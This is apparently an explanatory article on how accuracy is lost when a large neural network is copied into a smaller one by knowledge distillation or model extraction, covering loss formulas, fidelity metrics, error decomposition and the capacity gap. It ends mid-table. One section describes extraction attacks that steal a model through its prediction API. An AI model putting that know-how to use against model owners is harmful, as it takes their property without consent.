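# Performance loss when a large neural network is copied into a smaller one by distillation or model extraction

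## What does it mean to copy a large model into a smaller one, and how is the loss measured?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another. Usually, a company or laboratory has a large model that performs well but costs a lot to run, so it trains a smaller one to use instead. Model extraction follows much the same procedure without the owner's cooperation. An outsider sends inputs to the model, records its outputs, and trains a copy on them. In their basic form, both methods use only the original's outputs and none of its internal values. A smaller copy is usually less accurate than the original and disagrees with it on some inputs. The size of the measured loss depends on the metric and on what the copy is compared with, and published papers differ on both.

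### From an input to probabilities

Much of the evidence concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes how they work. The network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

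The architecture is the network's layout: the types of layer, the number of layers (the depth) and the number of values each layer passes on (the width). Designers choose the architecture before training sets the weights. For each training example, the training program computes the cross-entropy, which for an ordinary labelled example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the true class. It then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average cross-entropy.

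Capacity is harder to define and measure. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define it as a model's ability to fit many different functions, and call the set of functions that training can choose from the "hypothesis space". Cutting a network's width or depth shrinks that space. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) also includes how readily training finds a good function within the space. This matters because a small network may be able to represent a good solution that its training never reaches. The number of parameters (the weights and constants) is only a rough guide to the size of the space or to how readily training finds a good function in it. A convolutional network, for instance, applies one small filter at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer parameters than a network that connects every pixel to every unit. *Improved Knowledge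 Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2019) uses the number of convolutional layers as a proxy for capacity, which is convenient but no more exact.

### Distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and standard form. It built on work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had compressed large collections of models into single models. The trained model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student.

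The method rests on the observation that a teacher's output contains more than its answer. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times larger than the one it assigns to "carrot". Ratios of this kind carry information about how the teacher generalises to new inputs. The full set of probabilities is the soft label. The teacher's single top answer, the hard label, discards the ratios. (Some distillation papers use "hard label" for the true class from the dataset; here that is the "true label".)

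In practice the interesting probabilities are often too small to matter. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a teacher might give one particular 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and numbers that size barely move the cross-entropy. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

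$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If a teacher's logits for three classes are 6, 2 and 0, its probabilities are about 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002 at $T=1$, and about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at $T=4$. The order stays the same, but at $T=4$ the gap between the second and third classes is large enough to affect the student's training.

The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

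$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},\,q^{(T)}\big), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

In this formula, $y$ is the true label, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for all others; $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, with the temperature in the superscript; and $H$ is the cross-entropy. The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on true labels, and the right-hand term trains the student to match the teacher's softened probabilities. The coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the soft-label term (the signals that adjust the network's weights) by a factor of about $T^2$, so the term is multiplied by $T^2$ to compensate. After training, the student runs at $T=1$. Many papers write the right-hand term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures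 how much one probability distribution differs from another. It differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that depends on the teacher, so the student's training is the same.

Hinton and colleagues argue for keeping the true labels in the loss because a small student typically cannot match the soft labels exactly, and it helps if its errors lean toward the correct answer. They got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the soft ones. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, use a soft-label weight of $\alpha = 0.9$ and $T = 4$, which they describe as popular choices. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, drop the true labels in their main experiments to isolate what comes from the teacher. They use $\alpha$ for the weight on the true labels, so their setting is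 $\alpha = 0$ where most papers would write $\alpha = 1$.

The best temperature depends on the student's size. At very high $T$, the soft-label term approaches a squared difference between the two sets of logits, in which every class counts equally. At lower $T$, it gives little weight to classes with very low teacher probabilities. On MNIST, students with 300 or more units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8, whereas students with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. Hinton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a student much too small to learn everything in the teacher's output benefits from ignoring the least likely classes.

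For language models, the same loss applies at every position in a text. The classes are the tokens in the vocabulary (words or pieces of words), and the teacher assigns each one a probability of coming next.

### Extraction

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, described model extraction attacks on commercial services that sold predictions by the query. The attacker has no access to the target's parameters or training data, and may not know what type of model it is. They submit inputs to the target, record the outputs, and use these pairs to build a surrogate that should behave like the target. Other papers call the target the "victim" or "oracle" and the surrogate the "substitute".

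An attacker can sometimes build a surrogate without training it. For simple models, Tramèr and colleagues treat the target's answers as equations and solve for the parameters, which takes $d+1$ queries for a logistic regression with $d$ inputs. This recovers the original model, so there is no loss from a smaller size. For deep networks, the general method is to train the surrogate on the target's answers. *CREDIT* (2026), a paper on proving ownership of stolen models, describes knowledge distillation as the most common way to carry out an extraction. The loss function can then be the one given above, without the true-label term if the attacker has no true labels.

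Distillation and model extraction differ mostly in what the person doing the copying has to work with. The teacher's owner normally has the original training data and can reuse it, while an outsider has to find other inputs, which may be related images, unrelated images or artificial ones. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that about a third gave the attacker original training data, which makes those experiments similar to ordinary distillation.

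The answers may also contain less information. Jagielski and colleagues list the possible levels of access: the top label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, all the scores, or the raw logits. With only hard labels, the surrogate is trained as if all the target's answers were correct, including its mistakes. An owner can run the teacher on as much data as computing power allows, while an outsider has a limited query budget because they pay for each query and may attract attention. Oliynyk and colleagues test budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries; some earlier attacks that used only artificial images needed millions.

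Unlike distillation, model extraction is done without the model owner's consent. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to attacks on AI, describes intent and legitimacy as the fundamental distinction between the two, and adds that many providers' terms of service forbid distillation. A distiller deliberately picks a small student, but an outsider who does not know the target's architecture has to guess at one, so the surrogate may be smaller or larger than the target.

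### Accuracy, joint accuracy and fidelity

Oliynyk and colleagues define the measures as shares of test inputs. Accuracy is the share that a model answers correctly. Joint accuracy is the share that the original and the copy both answer correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is right.

Suppose there are 1,000 test images. The original is right on 950 and the copy on 900. Both are right on 880, and on 15 more they make the identical mistake. The images divide up as follows:

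| | Copy right | Copy wrong, same answer as original | Copy wrong, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right (950) | 880 | 0 | 70 |
| Original wrong (50) | 20 | 15 | 15 |

The copy's accuracy is 90%, joint accuracy is 88%, and fidelity is (880 + 15) / 1,000, or 89.5%. The accuracy shortfall, which is the original's accuracy minus the copy's, is 5 percentage points, or 50 images. The two models give different answers on 105 images, more than twice that number, partly because the copy's 20 fresh successes offset some of its 70 fresh errors in the shortfall. A modest shortfall can therefore hide a fair amount of change. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence of a successful distillation.

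Two accurate models often agree simply because both are often right, so high fidelity alone doesn't show that one was copied from the other. With accuracies of 95% and 90%, fidelity cannot fall below 85%, even if nobody copied anything. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three models trained independently to accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, yet this doesn't make the middle one a better copy. As a control, they propose training another student by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher, then checking whether the real student agrees with its own teacher more than the control student agrees with that same teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) also uses controls, and counts agreement separately where the teacher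 is right and where it is wrong. In the earlier example, the copy matches the original on 93% of the original's correct answers but on only 30% of its errors. The second figure is more informative about copying, since shared mistakes are harder to explain by both models having learned the task.

Papers use different names for the same measure. Tramèr and colleagues report "extraction accuracy", which is agreement with the target and therefore the same as fidelity. They measure it both on ordinary test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model could accept. A copy can do well on the test data and badly on the uniform inputs.

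### What to compare the copy with

The accuracy shortfall is the original's accuracy minus the copy's, which is how much accuracy a user loses by switching from the large model to the small one. Papers on language models often report cross-entropy on unseen text, and the equivalent measure there is the copy's cross-entropy minus the original's.

Judging whether copying helped requires a same-size baseline, which is the copy's architecture trained on true labels without help from the original. The shortfall does not measure this. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It reached 41.09% accuracy alone and 44.57% with a teacher. Jagielski and colleagues use the same test for extraction, counting their attack on a large image classifier as successful if the surrogate beats the same architecture trained on public labels.

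Another comparison holds the student fixed and changes the teacher. Past some point, a stronger teacher can unexpectedly produce a worse student, a finding called the "capacity gap". Neither the shortfall nor the baseline can reveal this, because it is a difference between copies of two different teachers.

A copy can perform worse than its original and still beat the baseline, a small network trained without the large one's help. In the MNIST experiment of Hinton and colleagues, the large network made 67 errors on the test set, a smaller one trained alone made 146, and the smaller one trained with soft labels made 74. Distillation therefore closed about nine-tenths of the gap in errors between the small network trained alone and the large one. However, the baseline was weak, because the large network was trained with dropout (a technique against overfitting) and randomly shifted images,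 and the small one with neither. A better-trained baseline would probably have left less room for improvement.

In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, Yaşar (2026) reports much smaller differences for ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. The distilled student was about half a point less accurate than its teacher, and its gain over the baseline was too small to distinguish from zero. Teacher and student still disagreed on nearly 5% of the test images. Cho and Hariharan found that on ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, standard distillation left a ResNet-18 student slightly worse than the same network trained alone.

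| Experiment | Original's accuracy | Same-size baseline | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues, MNIST | 99.33% | 98.54% | 99.26% |
| Yaşar, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.36% | 94.86% | 94.91% |
| Cho and Hariharan, ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, ImageNet | 73.30% | 69.76% | 69.21% |
| Cho and Hariharan, ResNet-50 to ResNet-18, ImageNet | 76.15% | 69.76% | 69.05% |

The last two rows also show a small capacity gap, because the student got 0.16 points worse even though the teacher improved by almost three points.

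A student can outperform its teacher. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teachers into five students each for a particle physics task, identifying which particle produced a spray of others. All 30 students beat their same-size baselines on the main measure, and stronger teachers almost always gave better students. Every student of the weakest teacher outperformed it, so the shortfall was negative. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the true labels, from which the students also learn, and to a regularising effect of the soft labels. Stanton and colleagues point out that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could never outperform it.

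## Why can a smaller network not learn everything a larger one knows?

A smaller network can perform worse than a larger one for three reasons. It may have no setting of its weights that reproduces the larger network's function, training may fail to find a good setting that exists, or there may be too few training examples to identify the right function. A test score combines the effects of all three, although they need different remedies. More examples help when examples are scarce, and longer training can help when training stopped too early, but neither lets a network reproduce a function it cannot represent.

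### Three sources of loss

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the three losses as a sum. Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of a function $f$ on new inputs, and let $f^*$ be the best possible function. Within the small network's hypothesis space, $f_F$ is the best function, $f_n$ is the one that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $\hat f$ is the one that training actually returns. Then

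$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the split is exact. Bottou and Bousquet average each term over random draws of the training set. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same three-way split for deep networks, where estimation error is called "statistical error".

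Suppose someone fits a straight line to points scattered around a parabola. Even the best possible line can't match the parabola, and the remaining gap is the approximation error. With only five points, the fitted line will probably differ from the best possible line, which adds estimation error. If the fitting program stops early, it returns a worse line still, which adds optimisation error. A million points and a perfect fitting program would make the last two errors negligible, but the approximation error would remain because a straight line can't curve.

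Bottou and Bousquet also set out how each error typically responds to a change in the network, the data or the training:

| | More examples | More exact training | Larger hypothesis space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No change | No change | Falls |
| Estimation error | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Optimisation error | Varies | Falls | Varies |

A small network has an advantage in the middle row, estimation error. For a simple family of models with $d$ parameters, this error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, so using four times as many examples or a quarter as many parameters halves the bound. A small network therefore needs fewer examples to get close to its best possible performance, but that performance is worse than a larger network's best.

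The same split applies to copying, with the original's function in place of $f^*$. The sum then measures how far the copy falls short of the original, but leaves out the original's own mistakes, which the copy may inherit. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study this in a model with three small networks: one that defines the true task, a teacher that lacks one of the factors in the task, and a student trained on the teacher. They prove that strengthening the missing factor raises the student's error on the true task but leaves its distance from the teacher exactly unchanged. Enlarging the student would not fix this, because the missing factor never enters the teacher's outputs. They suggest comparing the two errors. If the student matches the teacher well but still does badly on the task, the teacher is the source of the problem.

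### Functions the small network cannot represent

A student network whose size is fixed in advance is not guaranteed to approximate its teacher as closely as one likes. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) restates a classical result that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, but the result assumes that the designer can keep adding units. For general functions, the number of parameters such a network needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A deep network can reach the same accuracy with far fewer parameters when the function is built up from simpler functions of a few variables each.

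Busbridge and colleagues point out that a teacher changes how the student learns but does not change its hypothesis space, the set of functions it can represent. The teacher can help the student find a better function within that set, which is why a distilled student often beats a baseline of the same size.

This kind of loss is hard to demonstrate in a real network, because proving that a network cannot represent a function requires ruling out every possible set of weights. Direct evidence of a representational limit therefore comes mostly from models simple enough to solve by hand. Experiments on real networks have been better at showing that a small network could have done better than it did, since finding one better set of weights is enough to prove it.

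### Functions that training does not find

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained networks with a single hidden layer on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which the task is to identify the sounds. A shallow network with about 12 million parameters, trained on the true labels, got 23.1% of the sounds wrong, while a network with three hidden layers and about as many parameters got 21.9% wrong. They then trained a shallow network of the same size to match the logits of a teacher, an ensemble of nine convolutional networks. Its error was 21.6%, slightly lower than the deeper network's.

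The copy learned from the same recordings, with the teacher's outputs in place of the labels. It also had an extra linear layer, which sped up training but did not expand what the network could represent. The shallow network could therefore already represent the better function, but training on labels had failed to find it. Ba and Caruana attribute this largely to overfitting. The failure was thus partly a problem of estimation, since the teacher's outputs carry more information per example than the labels do.

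In Ba and Caruana's experiments, a smaller shallow network always did worse than a larger one trained on the same teacher. But both kept improving as the teacher improved, so they concluded that neither had run out of capacity. Copying brought little benefit at around a million parameters, where the shallow network trained on labels, the deeper network and the shallow copy all had similar accuracy.

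Stanton and colleagues ruled out a representational limit more cleanly by giving the student the same architecture as its teacher, so that the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution. They used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and replaced one type of layer so that identical weights would always give identical predictions. After 300 passes through the data, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on only 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, agreement reached 83.3%, and the last 4,000 of those passes added only about two percentage points.

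They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training still settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights, before any training, made no measurable difference to the student's predictions. A perfect solution existed, but ordinary training reached it only when the student started with a large enough share of the teacher's final weights, which an outsider copying a model through its outputs does not have.

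A small network's starting weights can also affect how well it does on new inputs. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) describes experiments in which researchers trained a network on MNIST, deleted most of its connections, and retrained what was left. When they reset the surviving weights to their original starting values, the reduced network kept the full network's accuracy until only about 3% of the weights remained. With new random starting values, accuracy began to fall when about 21% remained. All the networks with at least 5% of their weights fitted the training set perfectly, so at those sizes the networks with new starting values were less accurate because they generalised worse. In the sum above, this is estimation error, even though a change in the starting weights caused it. A change in the training procedure can affect more than one of the three sources of error, although the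 formula lists them separately.

### Too few examples

A teacher can label any input, so the number of examples for distillation is limited only by the number of suitable inputs and the computation needed to run the teacher. For CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana added a million unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 in the training set. A shallow network with one convolutional layer had an error of 21.8% when trained on the labels. The same architecture trained to copy an ensemble of four deeper networks on the enlarged set had an error of 14.2%, against 11.0% for the ensemble. The experiment changed both the targets and the number of images, so it doesn't separate their effects. On TIMIT there were no extra recordings to use, and Ba and Caruana give this as the reason that even their largest shallow copy had a higher error (20.0%) than its teacher (18.5%).

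However, more examples can make optimisation harder. Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to CIFAR-100 and distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56. The student's agreement with the teacher on unseen images rose but stayed below 80%, while agreement on the training images fell to 95%. The extra images gave the student more information about the teacher's function, but also more outputs to match during training.

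Examples also do not help if they illustrate something the student cannot represent. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which the difference between teacher and student is a vector. The student learns only the component of that vector that the training data expose, and a low-capacity student learns only the part of that component it can represent. It cannot learn the rest of that component, however many examples it sees. Adding data can therefore stop helping well before the student matches the teacher, at a point that depends on both the student and the data.

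### A model that can be solved exactly

Busbridge and colleagues isolate the representational limit in a model based on kernel regression, a method in which the learned function is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. They assume unlimited data and exact fitting, which removes estimation and optimisation errors, so any remaining loss comes from restrictions on the functions that the teacher and student can use.

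The target is a sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, each with a coefficient $a_i$:

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}a_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

The basis functions are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The length, or norm, of any function is therefore the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. The distance between two functions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients.

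The teacher may use only the first $m$ basis functions, with a norm of at most $T$ (a limit here, not a temperature). The student may use only the first $n$, with a norm of at most $D$. Busbridge and colleagues assume that $D\le T$ and that $T$ is smaller than the norm of the target. The teacher is fitted as closely as possible to the target within its limits. The student is then fitted as closely as possible within its own limits, but only to the teacher, not to the target.

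Write $A_m=\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_m^2}$ for the norm of the target's first $m$ terms. If $A_m\le T$, the teacher copies those coefficients exactly. If $A_m$ is larger, it has to shrink them, and the closest function within the limit is the one that multiplies them all by the same factor:

$$C=\min\left(1,\frac{T}{A_m}\right)$$

The teacher's error has two parts, one from shrinking the coefficients it has and one from the basis functions it lacks:

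$$e_{\text{teacher}}=\sqrt{(1-C)^2A_m^2+\sum_{i>m}a_i^2}$$

The student can copy only the basis functions that both networks have, of which there are $k=\min(m,n)$. The teacher's coefficients on these are $Ca_i$. If together they still exceed the student's own limit, the student shrinks them again by a factor

$$Q=\min\left(1,\frac{D}{C A_k}\right)$$

Its error relative to the target is therefore

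$$e_{\text{student}}=\sqrt{(1-CQ)^2A_k^2+\sum_{i>k}a_i^2}$$

The product of the two factors simplifies to $CQ=\min(1,\;T/A_m,\;D/A_k)$, which makes the effect of a larger teacher easy to see. While $m$ is smaller than $n$, each basis function that the teacher gains is one that the student can copy, and the student's error does not rise. Once $m$ reaches $n$, $k$ stays at $n$, and $T/A_m$ is the only quantity that still changes. It falls as the teacher gets broader. From there on, the student's error can stay level or rise, but it cannot fall. (The proof printed in the paper attributes the rise to a falling $Q$. By the formulas above, $Q$ can only stay level or increase at this stage, and it is $C$ that falls.)

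### A worked example

In this example, the target has 16 coefficients, all equal to 2, so its norm is 8. The other values are $T=3.5$, $D=3$ and $n=2$. The student's two coefficients have a norm of at most 2.83, so the student never reaches its own limit and $Q=1$ throughout.

| Teacher's basis functions ($m$) | Shrinking factor $C$ | Each coefficient the student copies | Teacher's error | Student's error |
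|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 (one only) | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7.48 | 7.48 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 7.21 | 7.48 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.75 | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| 16 | 0.4375 | 0.875 | 4.50 | 7.65 |

The student's error never falls below $\sqrt{14\times 2^2} \approx 7.48$, the contribution of the 14 basis functions that the student lacks. A better teacher cannot lower this floor. Neither can more data or longer training, since both are already unlimited in the model.

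After $m=3$, the student's error rises because the teacher has to spread a limited norm over more basis functions, which shrinks the two coefficients that the student can copy. A teacher with 16 basis functions and a norm of 3.5 is much closer to the target overall, but those two coefficients are less than half their original size. The student's squared error is then about 58.5, of which 56 comes from the functions the student lacks and only 2.5 from the smaller coefficients. Without the limit $T$, the teacher would keep every coefficient at 2, and the student's error would stay at 7.48 (the square root of 56) for any teacher with two or more basis functions. In this model, a difference in size alone therefore produces the floor, but a capacity gap arises only if the teacher also loses some of what the student could have learned.

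Busbridge and colleagues ran the same calculation with 1,000 coefficients drawn at random between −1 and 1, with $T=5$ and $D=4.5$, and got the same U-shaped curve for students of several sizes. With those limits, the formulas imply that the curve usually starts to rise a little after the teacher becomes larger than the student. For all but the smallest students, $D$ is at first the tighter limit, so the shrinking of the teacher's coefficients doesn't affect the student until the teacher has roughly a quarter more basis functions than the student.

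They believe that the principle carries over to neural networks, but the norm limit is the weak point in that step. The model holds $T$ fixed as the teacher grows, whereas ordinary training sets no such fixed limit, and a larger network may well be able to represent a function with a larger norm. If $T$ rose to 8 in the example, the broadest teacher would reproduce the target exactly and the student would be back at 7.48. For the explanation to hold in practice, a stronger teacher would have to be *worse* than a weaker one at the part of the task that the student can manage. This may happen, but the derivation assumes the conditions for it and gives no evidence that real networks meet them.

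The model also leaves out the main benefit of distillation, which is that a teacher helps with estimation and optimisation errors. The model sets these errors to zero, so a student trained directly on the target would always do at least as well as a distilled student, because both choose from the same functions. In the example, it would reach 7.48 without a teacher. Real students often do better with a teacher, as Ba and Caruana's did. The model also assumes that the small network gets the first few features on a fixed list shared with the large one, but real networks learn their own features, and a small one may learn different features from a large one.

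A teacher might also be harder to learn from without being worse at anything. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses such a case in training for robustness, which aims for a classifier that still works when someone has altered its inputs to mislead it. The data contain one feature that the student can learn and another that it cannot represent. A teacher that also uses the unlearnable feature performs well on its own but teaches this student badly, because its outputs depend on something the student cannot detect. No norm limit forces this teacher to neglect the learnable feature.

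### The Mapping Problem

Busbridge and colleagues also looked for the effect in small neural networks, using an artificial task called the Mapping Problem. Each input is eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, followed by a pointer to one of the eight digit positions. If the digit at that position is 0, the correct answer is that same position. If it is 1 or 2, the correct answer is the other position that holds the same digit.

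For example, the digits might be 0 1 2 2 2 2 1 2, with positions numbered from 0. If the pointer is at position 0, the digit there is 0, so the network only has to check that digit and repeat the pointer, giving the answer 0. If the pointer is at position 1, the digit there is 1, and the network has to compare it with all the others to find the only other 1, at position 6, which is the answer. Busbridge and colleagues found that the U-shaped curve appears only when the task contains both easy and hard cases.

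All the networks had two hidden layers of equal width, and width was the only difference in architecture between teachers and students. Each network trained on at least 256,000 examples, or 20 per parameter if that was more, without repeats. The students were 128, 256 and 362 units wide, and the teachers ranged from 128 to 512.

As the teacher got wider, the student of width 256 first improved and then got worse, in both cross-entropy and accuracy. Students that were too small couldn't learn the task, and students that were large enough eventually matched the teacher. The capacity gap appeared only in students of intermediate size, and Busbridge and colleagues note that people often use distillation in this range.

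In a second experiment, they fixed the teacher's width at 512 and varied how long it trained, and therefore how many examples it saw. Again, past some point, further training improved the teacher but made the student worse. The teacher's architecture never changed, so its size alone cannot be the reason. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that a teacher eventually harms a weaker student by modelling the problem too completely. This fits the second half of the kernel model, in which a teacher's extra knowledge is of no use to the student, but the experiment imposed no norm limit, so it does not test the shrinking mechanism. They report results only over all inputs together, so we cannot tell whether the student lost accuracy on the easy cases, as that mechanism implies, or on the hard ones.

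The experiment shows that a capacity gap can occur in a trained neural network even when the data is always fresh and the teacher and student differ only in width. How often this happens in large networks, and how much accuracy is lost, depends on how much of a real teacher's extra knowledge the student cannot learn. The experiment cannot measure that, because its task is artificial and has only two kinds of input. Cho and Hariharan found signs of the same problem in image classifiers, where students matched their largest teachers least well. Language models are harder still to assess, because many students are trained on text the teacher has written, without access to its probabilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) argues that analyses based on soft labels do not transfer straightforwardly to students trained on a teacher's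 written-out reasoning.

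## Does a better teacher make a better student in image classification?

A more accurate teacher can produce a less accurate student, as Cho and Hariharan reported in 2019 and other groups have since found on several datasets. The difference is usually between a few tenths of a percentage point and about one point of accuracy, and it depends on how the student is trained. The cause is disputed. Cho and Hariharan blamed the student's limited capacity, while later work points to the probabilities that large teachers give to wrong answers.

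### Larger teachers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Cho and Hariharan trained the same students with progressively deeper or wider teachers on CIFAR-10. The teachers kept getting more accurate, but the students' accuracy rose and then fell. One student was WideResNet 16-1, a narrow network with 16 layers, which averaged 91.2% accuracy on its own. Both a teacher three times as wide and one eight times as wide improved on that, but the student averaged 92.3% with the first and 92.0% with the second, although the second teacher was itself more accurate (95.6% against 94.7%). Over five runs, the student's drop of 0.35 points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real.

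The student on ImageNet was always a ResNet-18. In some runs it learned from the teacher throughout training, and in others it learned from the teacher for only part of training and then from the true labels alone.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, taught throughout | Student, teacher dropped partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.76% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 69.43% | 70.99% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 69.21% | 70.84% |
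| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 69.05% | 70.65% |

Cho and Hariharan tried dropping the teacher because the standard runs were ahead of the baseline early in training but fell behind towards the end. They suggest that a small student cannot reduce both terms of the loss at once, so it fits the soft labels at the expense of the true ones. Dropping the teacher added about 1.6 points in every row and put all the students above the baseline. It did not change the students' order, and the student of a ResNet-152 teacher was slightly worse still (70.55%).

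Other groups got different results from nearly the same pair of networks. With a ResNet-34 teacher, Cho and Hariharan's standard student scored 0.55 points below its baseline. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found a gain of 0.15 points in *Teacher's pet*, using a teacher whose training they had stopped early. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reported a gain of 0.9 points for standard distillation in *Teach Less, Learn More*, with a teacher and a baseline as accurate as Cho and Hariharan's. The training recipe therefore matters more here than the choice of teacher, which changed the accuracy of Cho and Hariharan's standard students by only 0.38 points.

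### Is the student too small to match the teacher?

Cho and Hariharan tested whether a student matches a large teacher closely without becoming more accurate, or fails to match it at all. They counted how often WideResNet 16-1 and its teacher gave different answers on CIFAR-10 test images. The two disagreed on 6.3% of images when the teacher was three times as wide as the student, and on 7.0% when it was eight times as wide. Cho and Hariharan concluded that the student had too little capacity to find a function close to the largest teacher's.

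Their other measurements fit that conclusion less well. On the training images, the same student disagreed with the two teachers about equally often (1.70% and 1.69%). If it could not represent the wider teacher's function, one might expect it to disagree more with that teacher there too. This check is coarse, because both networks mostly give the true label on training images. On ImageNet, the soft-label loss on test images rose from 1.50 with the ResNet-34 teacher to 1.72 with the ResNet-50, but in the standard runs it was highest (3.36) with the ResNet-18 teacher, which had the same architecture as the student. Stanton and colleagues also doubt that capacity is the main reason for poor matching, since doubling a student's depth raised its agreement with the teacher by only two to three points.

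If the largest teacher's function is too complex for the student to match, a teacher with a simpler function should help. Cho and Hariharan tried to produce such a teacher by stopping its training early, reasoning that a large network trained briefly behaves like a smaller one. On CIFAR-10, they trained teachers for 35 to 80 passes through the data instead of 200, and every one of these produced a better student than the best fully trained teacher. The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Stopping a ResNet-50 teacher after 35 passes raised the student's accuracy from 70.65% to 70.95%, and stopping a ResNet-152 early raised it from 70.55% to 70.74%. Neither teacher produced a better student than a fully trained ResNet-18 did. Most of the improvement over standard distillation on ImageNet came from dropping the teacher partway through the student's training, not from stopping the teacher's own training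 early.

They also tried distilling in two steps, from the widest WideResNet to the middle one and then to the small student. The student averaged 92.0%, the same as when it learned directly from the widest teacher, and 0.3 points less than when it learned from a middle network trained on labels alone. On ImageNet, all the two-step chains did worse than a single step from one ResNet-18 to another. Mirzadeh and colleagues had more success with a similar chain, whose middle network they call a teacher assistant.

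### The probabilities of wrong answers

The rival explanation concerns "dark knowledge", the information in the probabilities that a teacher's soft labels assign to wrong classes. In *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) argue that large and small teachers rank the wrong classes in much the same order, but that large teachers give them more nearly equal probabilities. The student then has little to learn from the differences.

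They trace this to the features a network computes just before its final layer. In larger networks, images of the same class have more similar features, and the features of images from different classes are closer to right angles. An image's features then align strongly with its own class and about equally weakly with every other class. As a result, the true class gets a larger logit, the wrong classes get more similar ones, or both. In the extreme case, the soft label matches the true label and gives the student no extra information.

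In a made-up example with three classes, the true class's logit is 6 for the smaller teacher and 12 for the larger one. The other two logits are 3 and 1 for both teachers.

| Teacher and temperature | True class | Similar wrong class | Dissimilar wrong class | Gap between wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, $T=4$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.106 |
| Larger, $T=4$ | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
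| Larger, $T=20$ | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.027 |
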